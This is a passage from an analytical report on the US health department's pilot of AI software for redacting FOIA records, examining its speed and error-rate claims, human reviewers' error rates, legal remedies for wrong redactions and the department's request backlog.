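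HHS does not explain why the second test ran 43% faster. The documents in that test were shorter, averaging about 3 pages, compared with 12 in the first test, and may have had less text on each page or less to redact. HHS may also have used more computing power.

The spreadsheet results are harder to reconcile. At the smaller spreadsheet's rate of 117 cells a second, the larger one would have taken 33 minutes, but it took "a few days". If that means three full days, the system ran about 130 times slower on the larger spreadsheet. HHS puts both results under the heading "Weeks of work done in less than an hour", which fits only the smaller one.

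Long cells could explain the gap. Some cells held narratives of more than 1,100 words, though it is not clear whether both spreadsheets had them. If a page has 400 words, the system read about 180 words a second in the first document test, which is close to 117 cells a second at one or two words per cell. At that speed it would read about 47 million words in three days, an average of 200 words per cell in the larger spreadsheet. To reach that average, about 18% of the cells would have to hold 1,100 words if the rest held one word each. A list of patients' complaints could fit this pattern if one of its five or six columns held the patient's account.

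Other explanations are possible. The few days may include failed runs, human checking or waiting for other jobs to finish. Cloud companies often limit how much text a customer can send to a model each minute. The software may also have taken shortcuts with the smaller spreadsheet, such as skipping blank cells or making one decision for a whole column of Social Security numbers. Those shortcuts would be sensible, but 117 cells a second would then not measure how fast the AI reads cells. HHS could clear this up by publishing the number of words in each spreadsheet and the system's actual running time.

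The comparison with "weeks of work" also depends on what the cells contain. Two working weeks for 17,457 cells is more than 16 seconds a cell, which is reasonable for cells containing sentences, but an analyst can redact a whole column of birth dates at once.

### What an error rate below 5% could mean

HHS says records submitted for its review have so far met "the highest accuracy standard (<5% error rate)". It has not published this standard or said what it counts as an error. The figure could come from the contract, because HHS said in its 2025 purchase notice that other products could not meet "accuracy thresholds". The notice did not include a number.

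The meaning of 5% depends on what HHS is counting. In the first document test, it could be any of these:

| What HHS counts | Total | 5% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Redactions | 148,813 | About 7,440 |
| Pages | 13,089 | About 654 |
| Documents | 1,102 | About 55 |

If 5% of the redactions were wrong, there would be 7,440 mistakes in the whole test. If those fell at random, 44% of the pages and nearly all the documents would contain at least one. If only 5% of the documents contained a wrong redaction, random mistakes would total about 57. Real mistakes tend to cluster in difficult documents, so neither estimate is exact, but the first result would be far worse than the second.

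The error rate would look lowest if it were calculated per word. If a page has 400 words, each redaction covers two words, and the test's redactions were all correct and complete, then about 6% of the words needed redacting. A system that redacted nothing would therefore have an error rate of about 6%, even though it would expose everyone in the files.

HHS also does not say whether its rate covers missed redactions, over-redactions or both. If a set of records contains 10,000 items that the agency should withhold, and the system marks 10,200 items, 9,800 of them correctly, then it has missed 200 items and wrongly marked 400.

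- It leaves 200 items exposed, which is 2% of those it should have marked. Its recall is 98%.
- It wrongly withholds 400 items, which is 3.9% of those it did mark. Its precision is about 96%.

Both rates are below 5%, so HHS could truthfully report either. But if HHS counted both kinds of mistake together, the system would fail the standard, with 600 mistakes on 10,400 items (the 10,000 exempt ones and the 400 it should have left alone), or 5.8%. At these proportions, the system would have left about 2,900 exempt items visible in the first test and wrongly withheld about 5,800 others.

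A low average error rate can also hide poor performance on the hardest exemptions. Suppose 90% of the redactions are names and numbers, and 1% of those are wrong. The other 10% are trade secrets and internal advice, and 40% of those are wrong. The overall error rate would be 4.9%. A 40% error rate is plausible, since 46% of the sentences that Qwen marked as deliberative in its highest-recall run were marked incorrectly in the test by Larooij and Graus.

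For internal advice, the rate also depends on who decides the right answer. The two lawyers in the study by Baron and colleagues disagreed on 75 paragraphs, and for 69 of them, only the second lawyer wanted to withhold the paragraph. Measured against the second lawyer's markings, the first missed 30% of the privileged paragraphs, although fewer than 4% of the first lawyer's markings were wrong. An AI system that matched the first lawyer exactly would therefore get a perfect score if the first lawyer graded it and a poor one if the second did.

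### No missed names in the pages checked

Even if a sample is clean, other pages may contain missed names. Suppose 1% of the pages in the first test contain one. Each randomly chosen page then has a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance that 300 are all clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Someone who reads 300 random pages and finds no missed names can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%.

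The same reasoning works for any sample. If p is the true share of pages with a miss, the chance of finding none in n random pages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Random pages checked, with no misses | Highest plausible rate | Pages with a miss, out of 13,089 |
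|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 785 |
| 100 | 3% | 393 |
| 300 | 1% | 131 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 39 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. HHS does not say how many pages people checked or how it chose those pages, so nobody outside the department can tell which row applies.

The rule works only if the pages are a random sample. Three hundred pages from 25 long documents are weaker evidence than 300 from across the collection, because software that fails to recognise an unusual surname on one page will probably miss it on the next. If HHS checked only pages with redactions, it left out those on which the AI had found nothing. The people checking can also overlook a name. If they notice nine out of ten of the AI's misses, the limit for 300 pages rises from 131 to about 145.

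The result also covers only names, personal addresses and identifying numbers, which redaction software has long been best at finding. HHS does not report whether the system missed diagnoses, trade secrets, internal advice or indirect clues to someone's identity, such as "the only pharmacist in Red Creek".

HHS says "not a single name" was left unredacted, but the names of most government officials are public. Taken literally, the claim means the system over-redacted any such names in the pages, as it would if it removed Helen Marsh's name from her own email. HHS presumably means names that were exempt, but it gives no figure for over-redaction. If its error rate counts wrong redactions, the system could have missed no names and still have wrongly withheld thousands of passages.

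An average of 11.4 redactions a page would be normal for a list of patients but suspicious for a report on a factory's ventilation, so the average alone does not show whether the software redacts too much. The figure also depends on whether the software counts "Maria Delgado" as one redaction or two.

### How often human reviewers make mistakes

The most useful figures on human FOIA reviewers come from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), must periodically check whether IRS staff properly withhold information under Exemption 7, which covers law enforcement records.

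The audit results vary widely. TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Mandatory Review of Compliance* (2023) found mistakes in 18 of 83 requests (22%). The next year's audit found that staff had used the exemption properly in 98 of 99 requests (Blutstein, *FOIA News*, 2024). The latest audit, TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2026 Review of Compliance With the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), found improper redactions in 4 of 131 requests (3%). It also cites the 2025 audit, which found problems in 4 of 52 (8%).

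Part of the difference arises because auditors checked in 2023, but not in 2026, whether the IRS had released information it should have protected. In 2023, 11 of the 18 faulty requests had improper redactions and 13 had improper releases, so six had both. If the auditors had counted only improper redactions, the 2023 rate would have been 13%, still well above the later rates.

The 2023 audit also suggests that a second human check can miss mistakes, since managers had reviewed the faulty cases without correcting the errors. In 13 cases, staff had redacted information inconsistently within the same file. Software could probably help with this, since it can search a whole file for a name in seconds.

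TIGTA describes its method in enough detail for readers to judge the result. In 2026 the auditors drew a random sample from 1,118 requests in which the IRS had used Exemption 7. They estimated that about 35 of those requests contained improper redactions, and were 90% confident that the true number was between 12 and 78, or 1% to 7%. They did not count two cases in which staff had correctly withheld text but cited the wrong exemption. HHS has not said how it treats such cases.

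The IRS's 3% and HHS's "below 5%" may not be comparable. The IRS counted a request as faulty if it had even one improper redaction, and its sample covered more than 35,000 pages, or about 270 pages a request. A request of that length would contain about 3,000 redactions at the rate in HHS's first test, which was 11.4 a page. If HHS's rate is a share of redactions, 5% would mean about 150 mistakes in that request.

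Tax files also differ from HHS records, and auditors reading thousands of pages will miss some mistakes. But the audits show that an AI system could make some mistakes and still improve on current practice.

### Results from other agencies

No agency appears to have published a thorough accuracy test of AI redaction in its FOIA work. Figures for the tools Yildirim describes at Customs and Border Protection, the Interior Department and the Justice Department do not seem to be public. Several agencies had tested MITRE's prototype by 2023, but Jason Baron, who helped test it, said publicly only that it was "not perfect" and could be an enormous help in future. *Some Federal Agencies Looking to AI to Deal With FOIA Requests* (Edwards, 2023) summarises the reports.

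The Department of Homeland Security planned to use AI to find and redact sensitive text but had not yet deployed it, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. Like HHS, it did not classify its tool as high-impact.

The State Department has published much better figures, though for a simpler task. Its AI helps decide whether to declassify diplomatic cables when they are 25 years old. The department trained a model on human decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on more than 78,000 cables from 1997.

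Reported rates of agreement with human reviewers differ slightly. Government Executive (2023) put the rate at around 96%, FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* put it at 97% to 99%, and members of the project team, writing in FedScoop, put it at more than 97%. Federal News Network reported that Eric Stein, a senior State Department official, said some of the remaining 3% were problems with the data, not wrong decisions.

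These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the department declassified 98% of the cables from 1998. A program that declassified every cable would have agreed with 98% of the final decisions without identifying a single secret. If the 1997 cables were similar, 97% agreement is no better than that program would have achieved.

*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) gives more informative results, from the live review of the 1998 cables. The model gave each cable a score from 0 to 1. It recommended declassifying cables that scored below 0.1 and withholding those above 0.9, and left the rest to people. The reviewers then checked samples of its recommendations.

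| Check | AI's recommendation | Cables checked | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Declassify | 1,587 | 99.9% |
| First | Withhold | 1,427 | 86.9% |
| Second, after retraining | Declassify | 2,037 | 99.5% |
| Second, after retraining | Withhold | 405 | 58.1% |

An overall agreement rate would have hidden the 58.1% figure. The team had expected 85%, and traced the low figure to reviewers who had misinterpreted the declassification guidance, so at least some of the AI's apparent mistakes were the reviewers' own. HHS could have the same problem if it counts every change an analyst makes as an AI error.

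Even if the 99.5% figure is correct, one in six of the cables that should have stayed secret may have been released. The department accepted the AI's decision to declassify for 80% of the cables, and people decided the rest, withholding 2% of the total. If reviewers in the second check were right about the 0.5% of cables they would not have declassified, then out of every 1,000 cables, the AI wrongly declassified four and people withheld 20. Four of the 24 cables that should have stayed secret would then have been released. This estimate rests on only about ten disputed cables, so the true share could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large.

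Cables also have a uniform format, and the AI makes one decision about each whole cable. The HHS system has to choose individual passages to redact in many kinds of records and assign an exemption to each. Stehle and colleagues call automated FOIA review "a highly specialized task", and their FOIA work concentrated on other steps, such as matching new requests with earlier ones. By June 2024 the State Department's AI had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people needed to review by 80%, according to the department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). These results are a reason to try AI at HHS, but they don't show how accurately the HHS system redacts.

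### A test that would settle the matter

HHS already has most of what it needs for a proper test. HHS's July privacy assessment, *Anata Web Redaction Suite* (2026), allows testing on real records, and the suite's logs record both the AI's recommendations and the reviewers' edits.

HHS could start by drawing 1,000 pages at random from the requests the system has processed, including pages with no redactions. It should take only a few pages from any one document and include emails, scans, forms and spreadsheets. Before anyone sees the results, it should write down what counts as one item, what counts as an error and what error rates it would accept.

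Two experienced FOIA analysts from outside the project would then separately mark clean copies of the pages, without seeing the AI's proposals. They would need the rest of each document and the case file. A third expert would settle their disagreements. At five minutes a page, each analyst would need about 83 hours, and paying for that time would cost little compared with the $3.7 million contract.

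Comparing the AI's redactions with those HHS made in the past could reward over-redaction, although it would take less work. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told FedScoop that agencies tend to redact too much and that AI trained on their past responses will do the same. If HHS also used those responses as the answer key, it would score the unnecessary redactions as correct.

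The experts' version would serve as the answer key for three others:

1. The AI's proposals, saved before any contractor or analyst changed them.
2. The same pages after the pilot's normal human review.
3. A version by two other analysts working without AI.

The first would show how accurate the AI is by itself, and the second would show how many of its mistakes people correct and how many new ones they introduce. The third would provide the human error rate, which HHS has never published.

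For each version, HHS should report missed redactions and over-redactions separately, by exemption, along with the number of items. If the experts find 1,000 exempt items of one kind and the system misses 50, the true miss rate is probably between about 4% and 6.5%. If they find only 100 and the system misses five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. A random sample would probably contain plenty of names but few trade secrets, so HHS would have to add pages from files likely to contain them and report those results separately.

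The office that chose Anata's product should not run the test. HHS's inspector general could run it, much as TIGTA does at the IRS. The department would also need to repeat at least part of the test whenever it changes the AI model or its instructions, because the old results might no longer apply.

If one analyst with the AI made no more mistakes of either kind than two analysts without it, HHS would have good reason to let the AI do the first-level review. If the analyst with the AI did worse only on records containing trade secrets or internal advice, HHS could keep two analysts on those and use the AI for the rest.

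## Wrong redactions and the remedies for them

If HHS released the email about the eye-drop factory with Maria Delgado's name still beside the sentence about her eye, the release would harm her at once, and she could point to the page. But if HHS wrongly removed Helen Marsh's name, the reporter would see a black box labelled "(b)(6)", the code for Exemption 6, and could not tell whether it covered a senior official or a patient.

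HHS can restore Marsh's name later, as long as it keeps the original email, but it cannot take back Delgado's name once the requester has it. In *Human Rights Defense Center v. United States Park Police* (2025), the Park Police had accidentally released names and asked a court to undo the mistake. The federal appeals court in Washington held that neither FOIA nor a judge's general powers allow such an order against a requester.

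So there is a good case for taking more care over missed redactions, at least where they would expose a patient or an informant. Officials also have personal reasons to withhold. A federal employee who unlawfully discloses a company's trade secrets can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Staff who withhold records arbitrarily can be disciplined under FOIA, but only after a judge's finding and a separate investigation, and they almost never are.

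### How caution leads to over-redaction

A redaction system must either remove or leave visible each passage it is unsure about. Let p be the chance that a passage is exempt, M the harm from a missed redaction and O the harm from an over-redaction. Leaving the passage visible has an expected harm of p × M, and removing it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × O. Removing it therefore has the lower expected harm whenever p is greater than O ÷ (O + M).

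The table applies this rule to 1,000 doubtful passages whose chances of being exempt are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| Harm from a missed redaction | Cut-off | Passages removed | Wrongly removed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an over-redaction | 50% | 500 | 125 | 125 |
| 9 times as great | 10% | 900 | 405 | 5 |
| 99 times as great | 1% | 990 | 490 | About 0 |

Lowering the cut-off from 50% to 10% prevents 120 missed redactions and causes 280 more over-redactions. Lowering it again to 1% prevents only five more missed redactions and causes 85 more over-redactions.

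A low cut-off makes sense for Social Security numbers, since wrongly removing an occasional batch number does little damage. It is much harder to defend for internal advice, which HHS must release unless it foresees harm. If the requester sues, HHS also has to prove that the exemption applies, and a 10% chance that it does would not be nearly enough.

HHS has not said whether the pilot system uses scores like these, but an instruction such as "if in doubt, redact" would have a similar effect. The statistics HHS chose to report could also encourage over-redaction. In the pilot overview, HHS reports that the system missed no names in the pages people checked, but gives no figure for unnecessary redactions. If HHS judges a supplier mainly by missed names, the supplier has a strong incentive to make the software mark too much.

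On the other hand, AI could reduce needless withholding. Two analysts may disagree about whether to remove an official's name, and a nervous one may remove every name. If HHS tells the system to leave senior officials' names visible, the system should do so fairly consistently across thousands of pages, and staff can correct a bad instruction once instead of retraining every analyst. Requiring a reason for each redaction might also expose unjustified ones.

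But a bad instruction that nobody notices would cause the same over-redaction in every request. The written reasons will help requesters only if HHS sends them with the records, which it has not said it will do.

### What critics and supporters argue

David Cuillier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, told the *Washington Post* that AI redaction could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy", as Yildirim reports. The system's speed is one reason to take this warning seriously. An official who over-redacts by hand has to spend time on every page, but the HHS system made nearly 149,000 redactions in about eight hours, far more than any requester could challenge individually.

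The best reply is that an agency could use the same software to find text it should release. Cuillier does not oppose all uses of AI in FOIA work, and said in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* that AI is especially helpful for searching beyond basic keywords and finding more records.

Adam Marshall, who has spent more than a decade litigating FOIA requests for journalists, wants agencies to assess the risks of each use of AI before they adopt it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, published on 30 September 2026, he proposes judging each step by how likely AI is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Acknowledging a request or removing duplicates would be low-risk, while the decisions at the core of FOIA would be high-risk. Agencies would also have to test whether AI leads them to release more non-exempt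 information, and faster. Marshall thinks the White House budget office was wrong to leave FOIA processing off its list of uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact.

This is a sensible framework, although removing duplicates is riskier than Marshall suggests if the software treats two drafts with opposite conclusions as duplicates. The main objection is that careful assessment takes time, and requesters already wait too long. Marshall accepts that FOIA is "broken" and that AI's appeal is understandable. HHS could answer much of this objection by using AI now for low-risk steps while it tests the redactions.

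Baron and Wilczek make the strongest case for going further. They point out that human review is opaque too, like the AI that critics call a "black box" because nobody can fully explain its decisions. Requesters often wait years for a letter that barely explains what the agency searched or why it removed anything. Baron and Wilczek imagine an AI agent for every request that would send the requester samples of the redacted records, explain the redactions and answer questions before the agency finished processing the request. This would especially help with over-redaction, because the reporter could object to the removal of officials' names after seeing 20 emails instead of 400.

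They also draw on experience with AI in lawsuits. In hundreds of reported decisions about software that finds relevant documents, the parties rarely asked for a hearing on whether the process was fair and complete. However, companies suing each other usually have lawyers who can negotiate how to use the software. Most FOIA requesters have no lawyer, and the agency alone chooses the system and its instructions.

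Baron and Wilczek expect that reviewing every request by hand will eventually seem archaic and that people will audit the overall process instead. But they acknowledge that no redaction software is yet good enough to use without human quality control, and that judging foreseeable harm may be "a bridge too far" for today's AI. Their assessment supports HHS's choice to keep analysts in charge of the final decision.

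### The Epstein files

The US Justice Department made both kinds of mistake in 2026 when it released its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. It published more than three million pages on 30 January under a law Congress had passed specifically for these files, not under FOIA, but the task was similar. Staff had to protect the victims' identities, and the law barred them from withholding anything because it was embarrassing or politically sensitive.

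Some of the files identified victims. The department withdrew several thousand files that might have done so, and blamed "technical or human error". By then, people had downloaded many of them. Victims' lawyers said they had given the department a list of names in advance, so a simple search of the finished files for those names should have caught many of the mistakes.

Members of Congress who read the unredacted files in February found that the department had also removed too much. Yildirim quotes Representative Jamie Raskin's complaint of "tons of completely unnecessary redactions". Two other members objected that the department had hidden the names of six men. The department restored the names, and one of the members read them out in the House. According to later press reports, four of the men had no known link to Epstein and were in the file only because their pictures were in a photo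 line-up. By restoring the names, the department had apparently exposed people it should have protected.

There is no public evidence that AI played a part in these mistakes. The department said more than 500 lawyers and other staff had reviewed the files. The case shows that an agency can expose victims and also withhold far too much.

### Appeals and mediation

A requester who disagrees with a redaction can first appeal within HHS. The department must allow at least 90 days to file the appeal and normally has 20 working days to decide it. Appeals are free and do not require a lawyer.

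It is difficult to argue about text you cannot read, but the surrounding text often contains clues. The reporter could point out that the black box comes after "From:" on an email sent by the FDA's compliance office, so it probably covers an official's name. The reporter could also ask HHS to check whether any facts in a removed paragraph can be separated from the advice. MuckRock's *Three predictions about AI's impact on FOIA and how you can help* notes that many requesters now paste a denial into a chatbot and ask it to write the appeal. This is quick, but some of these appeals cite irrelevant or non-existent cases, which staff then waste time checking.

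HHS has not said how it handles appeals against redactions that the AI proposed. The appeals officer should read the original passage before looking at the AI's proposal. If HHS ran the same record through the same system again, the system would probably propose the same redaction.

Requesters can also ask for help from HHS's FOIA Public Liaison, whose job includes resolving disputes, or from the Office of Government Information Services, a mediator within the National Archives. Neither can force HHS to release anything. Mediation is most useful for fixing obvious mistakes, such as removing the name of the director who signed a public letter, and for agreeing on which redactions matter to the requester. It is less likely to settle a disagreement about trade secrets. A requester should not let the appeal deadline pass while waiting for a mediator.

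### Going to court

A requester can sue if the appeal fails, or without appealing if HHS misses its deadline for answering the request. HHS must prove that each exemption applies. The judge does not defer to the agency's conclusion and can read the unredacted records in private. The judge can order HHS to release wrongly withheld text and to pay the requester's legal costs, but cannot award damages for the delay. Baron and Wilczek note that only a "tiny percentage" of requesters can afford to sue over delays, and disputes about redactions cost at least as much to litigate.

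The agency usually defends its redactions with a sworn declaration and a *Vaughn* index, which lists what it withheld and why. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case in which the appeals court in Washington decided that requesters could not argue effectively without one. In discussing the standard these explanations should meet, Foster (2026) writes that transparency aims to encourage good behaviour in government and build public trust.

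A full index of the 148,813 redactions in the pilot's first document test would fill more than 7,400 pages at 20 entries a page. Judges can instead let agencies group similar redactions or explain a representative sample. If the sample contains many mistakes, the judge can order the agency to review the rest again.

### Whether an AI-written reason would satisfy a judge

*AI Meets FOIA Law* recommends that AI systems produce a *Vaughn* index identifying the exemption for every redacted passage. The HHS system seems well suited to this because it already assigns exemptions and writes reasons. But a draft index is not evidence that the reasons are true. Software cannot swear to the accompanying declaration, so an official must do so, based on personal knowledge or information learned through their work.

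Suppose the system removes Marsh's advice about the warning letter and cites the timing of the advice as the reason. The official still has to check the date of the FDA's decision and Marsh's role in it, and explain how release would damage similar discussions at the FDA. If the AI has the timing wrong, even a well-written explanation does not justify the redaction.

The official can also give a better reason than the AI did. Because the judge decides the case afresh, an agency can generally defend a correct redaction even if its first explanation was poor. A weak AI-written reason is therefore unlikely to lose the agency the case, though an AI-written reason isn't enough to win it either.

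The agency's sworn account of its review could cause more trouble. Agencies commonly declare that staff reviewed each record line by line to find text they could release. That would be false if analysts had checked only the passages the AI marked. Judges normally presume that such declarations are honest, but evidence that one was wrong can overcome that presumption and lead the judge to demand more information.

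No court appears to have published a ruling in 2025 or 2026 on whether an AI-written reason can support a redaction. A subcommittee of the federal FOIA Advisory Committee asked the Justice Department in 2024 for guidance on using AI in FOIA work, but the department had not issued any by the end of September 2026, according to Marshall.

### Requesting the prompts, reasons and logs

A requester who suspects that the AI removed too much could file a new FOIA request for its instructions, its reasons and the log of reviewers' changes. In France, a 2016 law lets people request the algorithms behind automated administrative decisions and appeal to a human reviewer, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026). FOIA has no special rule for AI, so American requesters have to rely on the ordinary law.

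In the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), the media lawyer Steve Zansberg writes that a court considering such a request would probably ask whether the material is an "agency record" and, if so, whether the government has proved that an exemption applies. As of September 2026, no court had published a decision applying FOIA or a state records law to officials' conversations with chatbots.

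Some governments have released such conversations anyway. The Texas transportation department handed over many of its employees' exchanges with ChatGPT. A request in Washington State revealed that a mayor had used ChatGPT for a letter seeking funds for a Native American tribe, and that half of the letter came from it word for word.

If the pilot uses the Anata suite, its logs are probably agency records, because HHS keeps them in its own cloud account, controls who can see them and uses them to document redactions. A separate law, the Federal Records Act, determines what agencies must preserve. The National Archives advises in its August 2026 memo, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, that using AI does not in itself create a federal record. Prompts and outputs that staff save in an agency system and use for official business probably are federal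 records. A log of employees' activity does not become a federal record merely because the agency keeps it, but it does if, for example, the agency uses it in an investigation.

In another example from the National Archives, an agency may require FOIA staff to keep the prompts they used to search for records, in case it has to describe the search in a declaration. The same reasoning supports keeping the instructions for redactions. But the memo also permits agencies to destroy an "intermediary" record once the final one exists. HHS could try to classify the AI's first proposals as intermediary records, and destroying them would erase the evidence of how much its analysts changed. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies which fail to create records of their dealings with AI effectively protect their decisions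 from oversight.

Even if HHS has the records, it might claim an exemption. Enid Zhou of the Electronic Privacy Information Center predicted in FedScoop's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* that agencies would try to protect some AI outputs as internal deliberation. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation reported in July 2026 that the Department of Housing and Urban Development had since withheld more than 100 documents about using AI to pick regulations to change or eliminate, claiming that the privilege for internal deliberation covered prompts and "deliberative AI input". Democracy Forward, which requested those documents, has sued several agencies for records of their AI use. The government denied most of the group's allegations in OPM's answer in *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026). No ruling on the privilege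 appears to be public.

HHS could argue that the deliberative process privilege protects the AI's suggested redactions, because an analyst makes the final decision. In *Amara Emuwa v. DHS*, the D.C. Circuit called a recommendation to a supervisor on a pending matter "a classic example of a deliberative document". But the privilege exists so that officials can speak frankly, and the possibility of disclosure will not make a language model's suggestions less frank. HHS would therefore find it hard to show that releasing them would cause the harm the law requires to justify withholding, although it might have a better argument for comments that analysts typed in reply. If HHS formally adopted the AI's reason as its own explanation, the privilege would probably no longer protect that reason.

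Anata could also object that its prompts are trade secrets under Exemption 4. The claim is plausible for instructions the company developed itself and keeps private, but much weaker for HHS's own guidance on how to apply FOIA.

The log can contain the exact words HHS removed, so the department would have to redact it before release. A useful version could still show the page number, the exemption, whether the AI or a person first proposed the redaction, and whether a reviewer changed it. The reporter should ask for the log soon, because HHS keeps it for only 18 months.

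### If HHS releases private information

People named in a record usually do not know that someone has requested it, so they cannot object before its release. Delgado might learn about the release only when a stranger calls her. HHS says in its privacy assessment that people with such concerns can use its established processes for privacy, FOIA, records and information security complaints. The assessment describes no separate process for mistakes involving the AI. Federal agencies must assess privacy breaches and decide whether to notify the people affected. HHS can remove a file from its website and ask the requester to delete their copy, but the requester can refuse.

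The Privacy Act of 1974 allows some people to sue over a wrongful disclosure, but Delgado would find it difficult to win. She would have to show that HHS acted intentionally or wilfully, which is harder than proving carelessness, and that she lost money as a result, because distress alone is not enough. If an analyst overlooked a name, that would probably not count as intentional or wilful, but it might if a manager knew that staff were skipping unmarked pages.

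The Privacy Act also generally covers only US citizens and permanent residents, and only files that the agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier. HHS says it does not retrieve records in the Anata suite this way. A patient whose details came from a Medicare file might still qualify because of how HHS kept the original, but Delgado's came from an ordinary email. She could try suing the government for negligence, but her success would depend partly on state law. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, gives patients no right to sue.

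Companies have a better chance of preventing a release, because HHS generally has to notify them first and they can ask a court to block it. But this protection depends partly on someone recognising the confidential information. If the AI does not mark "22 minutes at 118°C" and the analyst does not realise it is confidential, HHS may never contact the eye-drop company. The company could seek compensation from the government after the release, but its competitors could already be using the process.

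## Release, publication and the backlog

After an analyst approves the redactions in the 400 eye-drop emails, the reporter may still have to wait. The agency may need to consult the manufacturer, and it must write a formal response, send the files and consider whether to publish them.

### From approval to delivery

Executive Order 12600, from 1987, sets the rules for notifying the manufacturer. If the agency decides to release "22 minutes at 118°C" despite the company's objections, it must explain why and wait again so the company has time to go to court. An office could start this process earlier by writing to the company when the AI marks a possible trade secret, instead of after the second-level review. But if the AI marked too much, the office would send needless letters.

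The office then sends the reporter a response letter. According to HHS, all of its FOIA offices now state in these letters that they considered whether release would cause foreseeable harm. Because the sentence is standard, it is weak evidence that anyone considered this for a particular passage. HHS said in 2024 guidance that staff should also identify a specific harm and link it directly to the information they withhold.

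HHS does not explain how the pilot system helps deliver records. Sending a finished file takes minutes, so there is little time to save. For very large requests, offices often release records in monthly instalments, and faster redaction could make each instalment larger.

### The duty to publish

FOIA also requires agencies to publish some records without waiting for a request. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) lists four kinds: final opinions and orders in cases, certain policy statements, staff manuals that affect the public, and frequently requested records. Frequently requested records are released records that people have requested three or more times, or that are likely to attract further requests. If two more journalists ask for the eye-drop emails, the agency must put the releasable parts online.

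To follow this rule, staff have to notice when three requests concern the same records. Software can help, and CMS has already updated its tracking system to connect similar requests.

Publication makes a missed redaction more harmful, because anyone could find and copy Maria Delgado's name on a searchable public website before HHS noticed the mistake. Over-redaction is also harder to challenge when HHS publishes a record that nobody requested, because someone who objected to a redaction would have to request the record before they could appeal.

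### The Radical Transparency website

HHS uses the name "Radical Transparency" for the new website, which holds tens of thousands of records, and for other pages on subjects such as chemical contaminants in food and conflicts of interest on the CDC's vaccine committee.

It is unclear how many of the records are newly public. HHS already had an online FOIA library of released records, policies and frequently requested documents. In its May 2026 report, HHS described a central portal for frequently requested records and other proactive disclosures, which it expected to launch that spring. If the November website is that portal, much of its content may already have been public, or the law may have required HHS to publish it anyway. Putting scattered records in one place is still useful, because people often don't know which part of HHS holds what they want.

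The number of records is unremarkable by federal standards. FOIA offices across the government posted almost 4.2 million records under the duty to publish in fiscal year 2025, including 3.2 million from the Environmental Protection Agency, according to the Department of Justice. Agencies may count records differently.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had promised a broader release. After the April 2025 layoffs in HHS's FOIA offices, California Insider quoted his plan for "a website with all former FOIA requests and the documents that were produced", which he said would save people from requesting the same things repeatedly. Tens of thousands of records are unlikely to cover all former requests, because HHS closes more than 47,000 requests a year. But many requests produce no records, and others produce records that HHS should not publish, such as a patient's own file.

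HHS links the website to the pilot, but it is unclear whether any of the published records have been through the system. The link makes sense, because redaction is often the largest task in publishing a record that nobody is suing for. If the system is used this way, its mistakes could reach the public without a requester looking at the pages.

### How large the backlog is

The latest full figures cover the 2025 financial year, which ended on 30 September 2025, just after the Anata contract began. They therefore show the problem HHS wants the pilot to help with, not the pilot's results. The table combines data from HHS's reports and *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the FOIA mediator.

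| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 51,800 | About 55,000 | +6% |
| Requests closed | 46,923 | 47,489 | +1% |
| Overdue at year's end | 12,685 | 18,360 | +45% |
| Average time for a simple request | 24 days | 50 days | +103% |
| FOIA staff | 406 | 333 | −18% |
| Processing costs | $66.1 million | $49.8 million | −25% |
| Litigation costs | $14.2 million | $6.4 million | −54% |

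HHS says in its May report that the backlog rose by 64.68%, not 45%. It also says that overdue requests equalled 33% of those received, which fits OGIS's figure of 18,360. If that figure is right, a 64.68% rise would mean the backlog was about 11,150 a year earlier, so HHS may have used a different starting number or made a mistake.

The staff numbers also differ between sources. HHS (2026) counts 302 full-time FOIA employees, 10% fewer than the year before. OGIS's figure of 333 apparently includes the time of people who work on FOIA for only part of their week.

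Averages for the whole department hide large differences. The average wait for a simple request ranged from two days at the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration to 160 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). CMS received 33,003 requests, or 60% of the total, but had a backlog of only 3,360 at the end of the year. The quarterly figures from HHS (2025) show where most of the overdue requests were. These are for April to June 2025:

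| Office | Received | Closed | Overdue at the end of June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary | 1,339 | 111 | 8,787 |
| FDA | 2,826 | 1,886 | 4,905 |
| CMS | 8,227 | 8,265 | 3,507 |
| NIH | 446 | 385 | 1,193 |

The Office of the Secretary, where HHS is testing its AI system, received about a tenth of the department's requests that quarter but had nearly half of the overdue ones.

People who appeal also face long delays. HHS decided 214 appeals in 2025, down from 357, and its backlog of appeals was almost three times the number it received that year.

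### Layoffs and mergers

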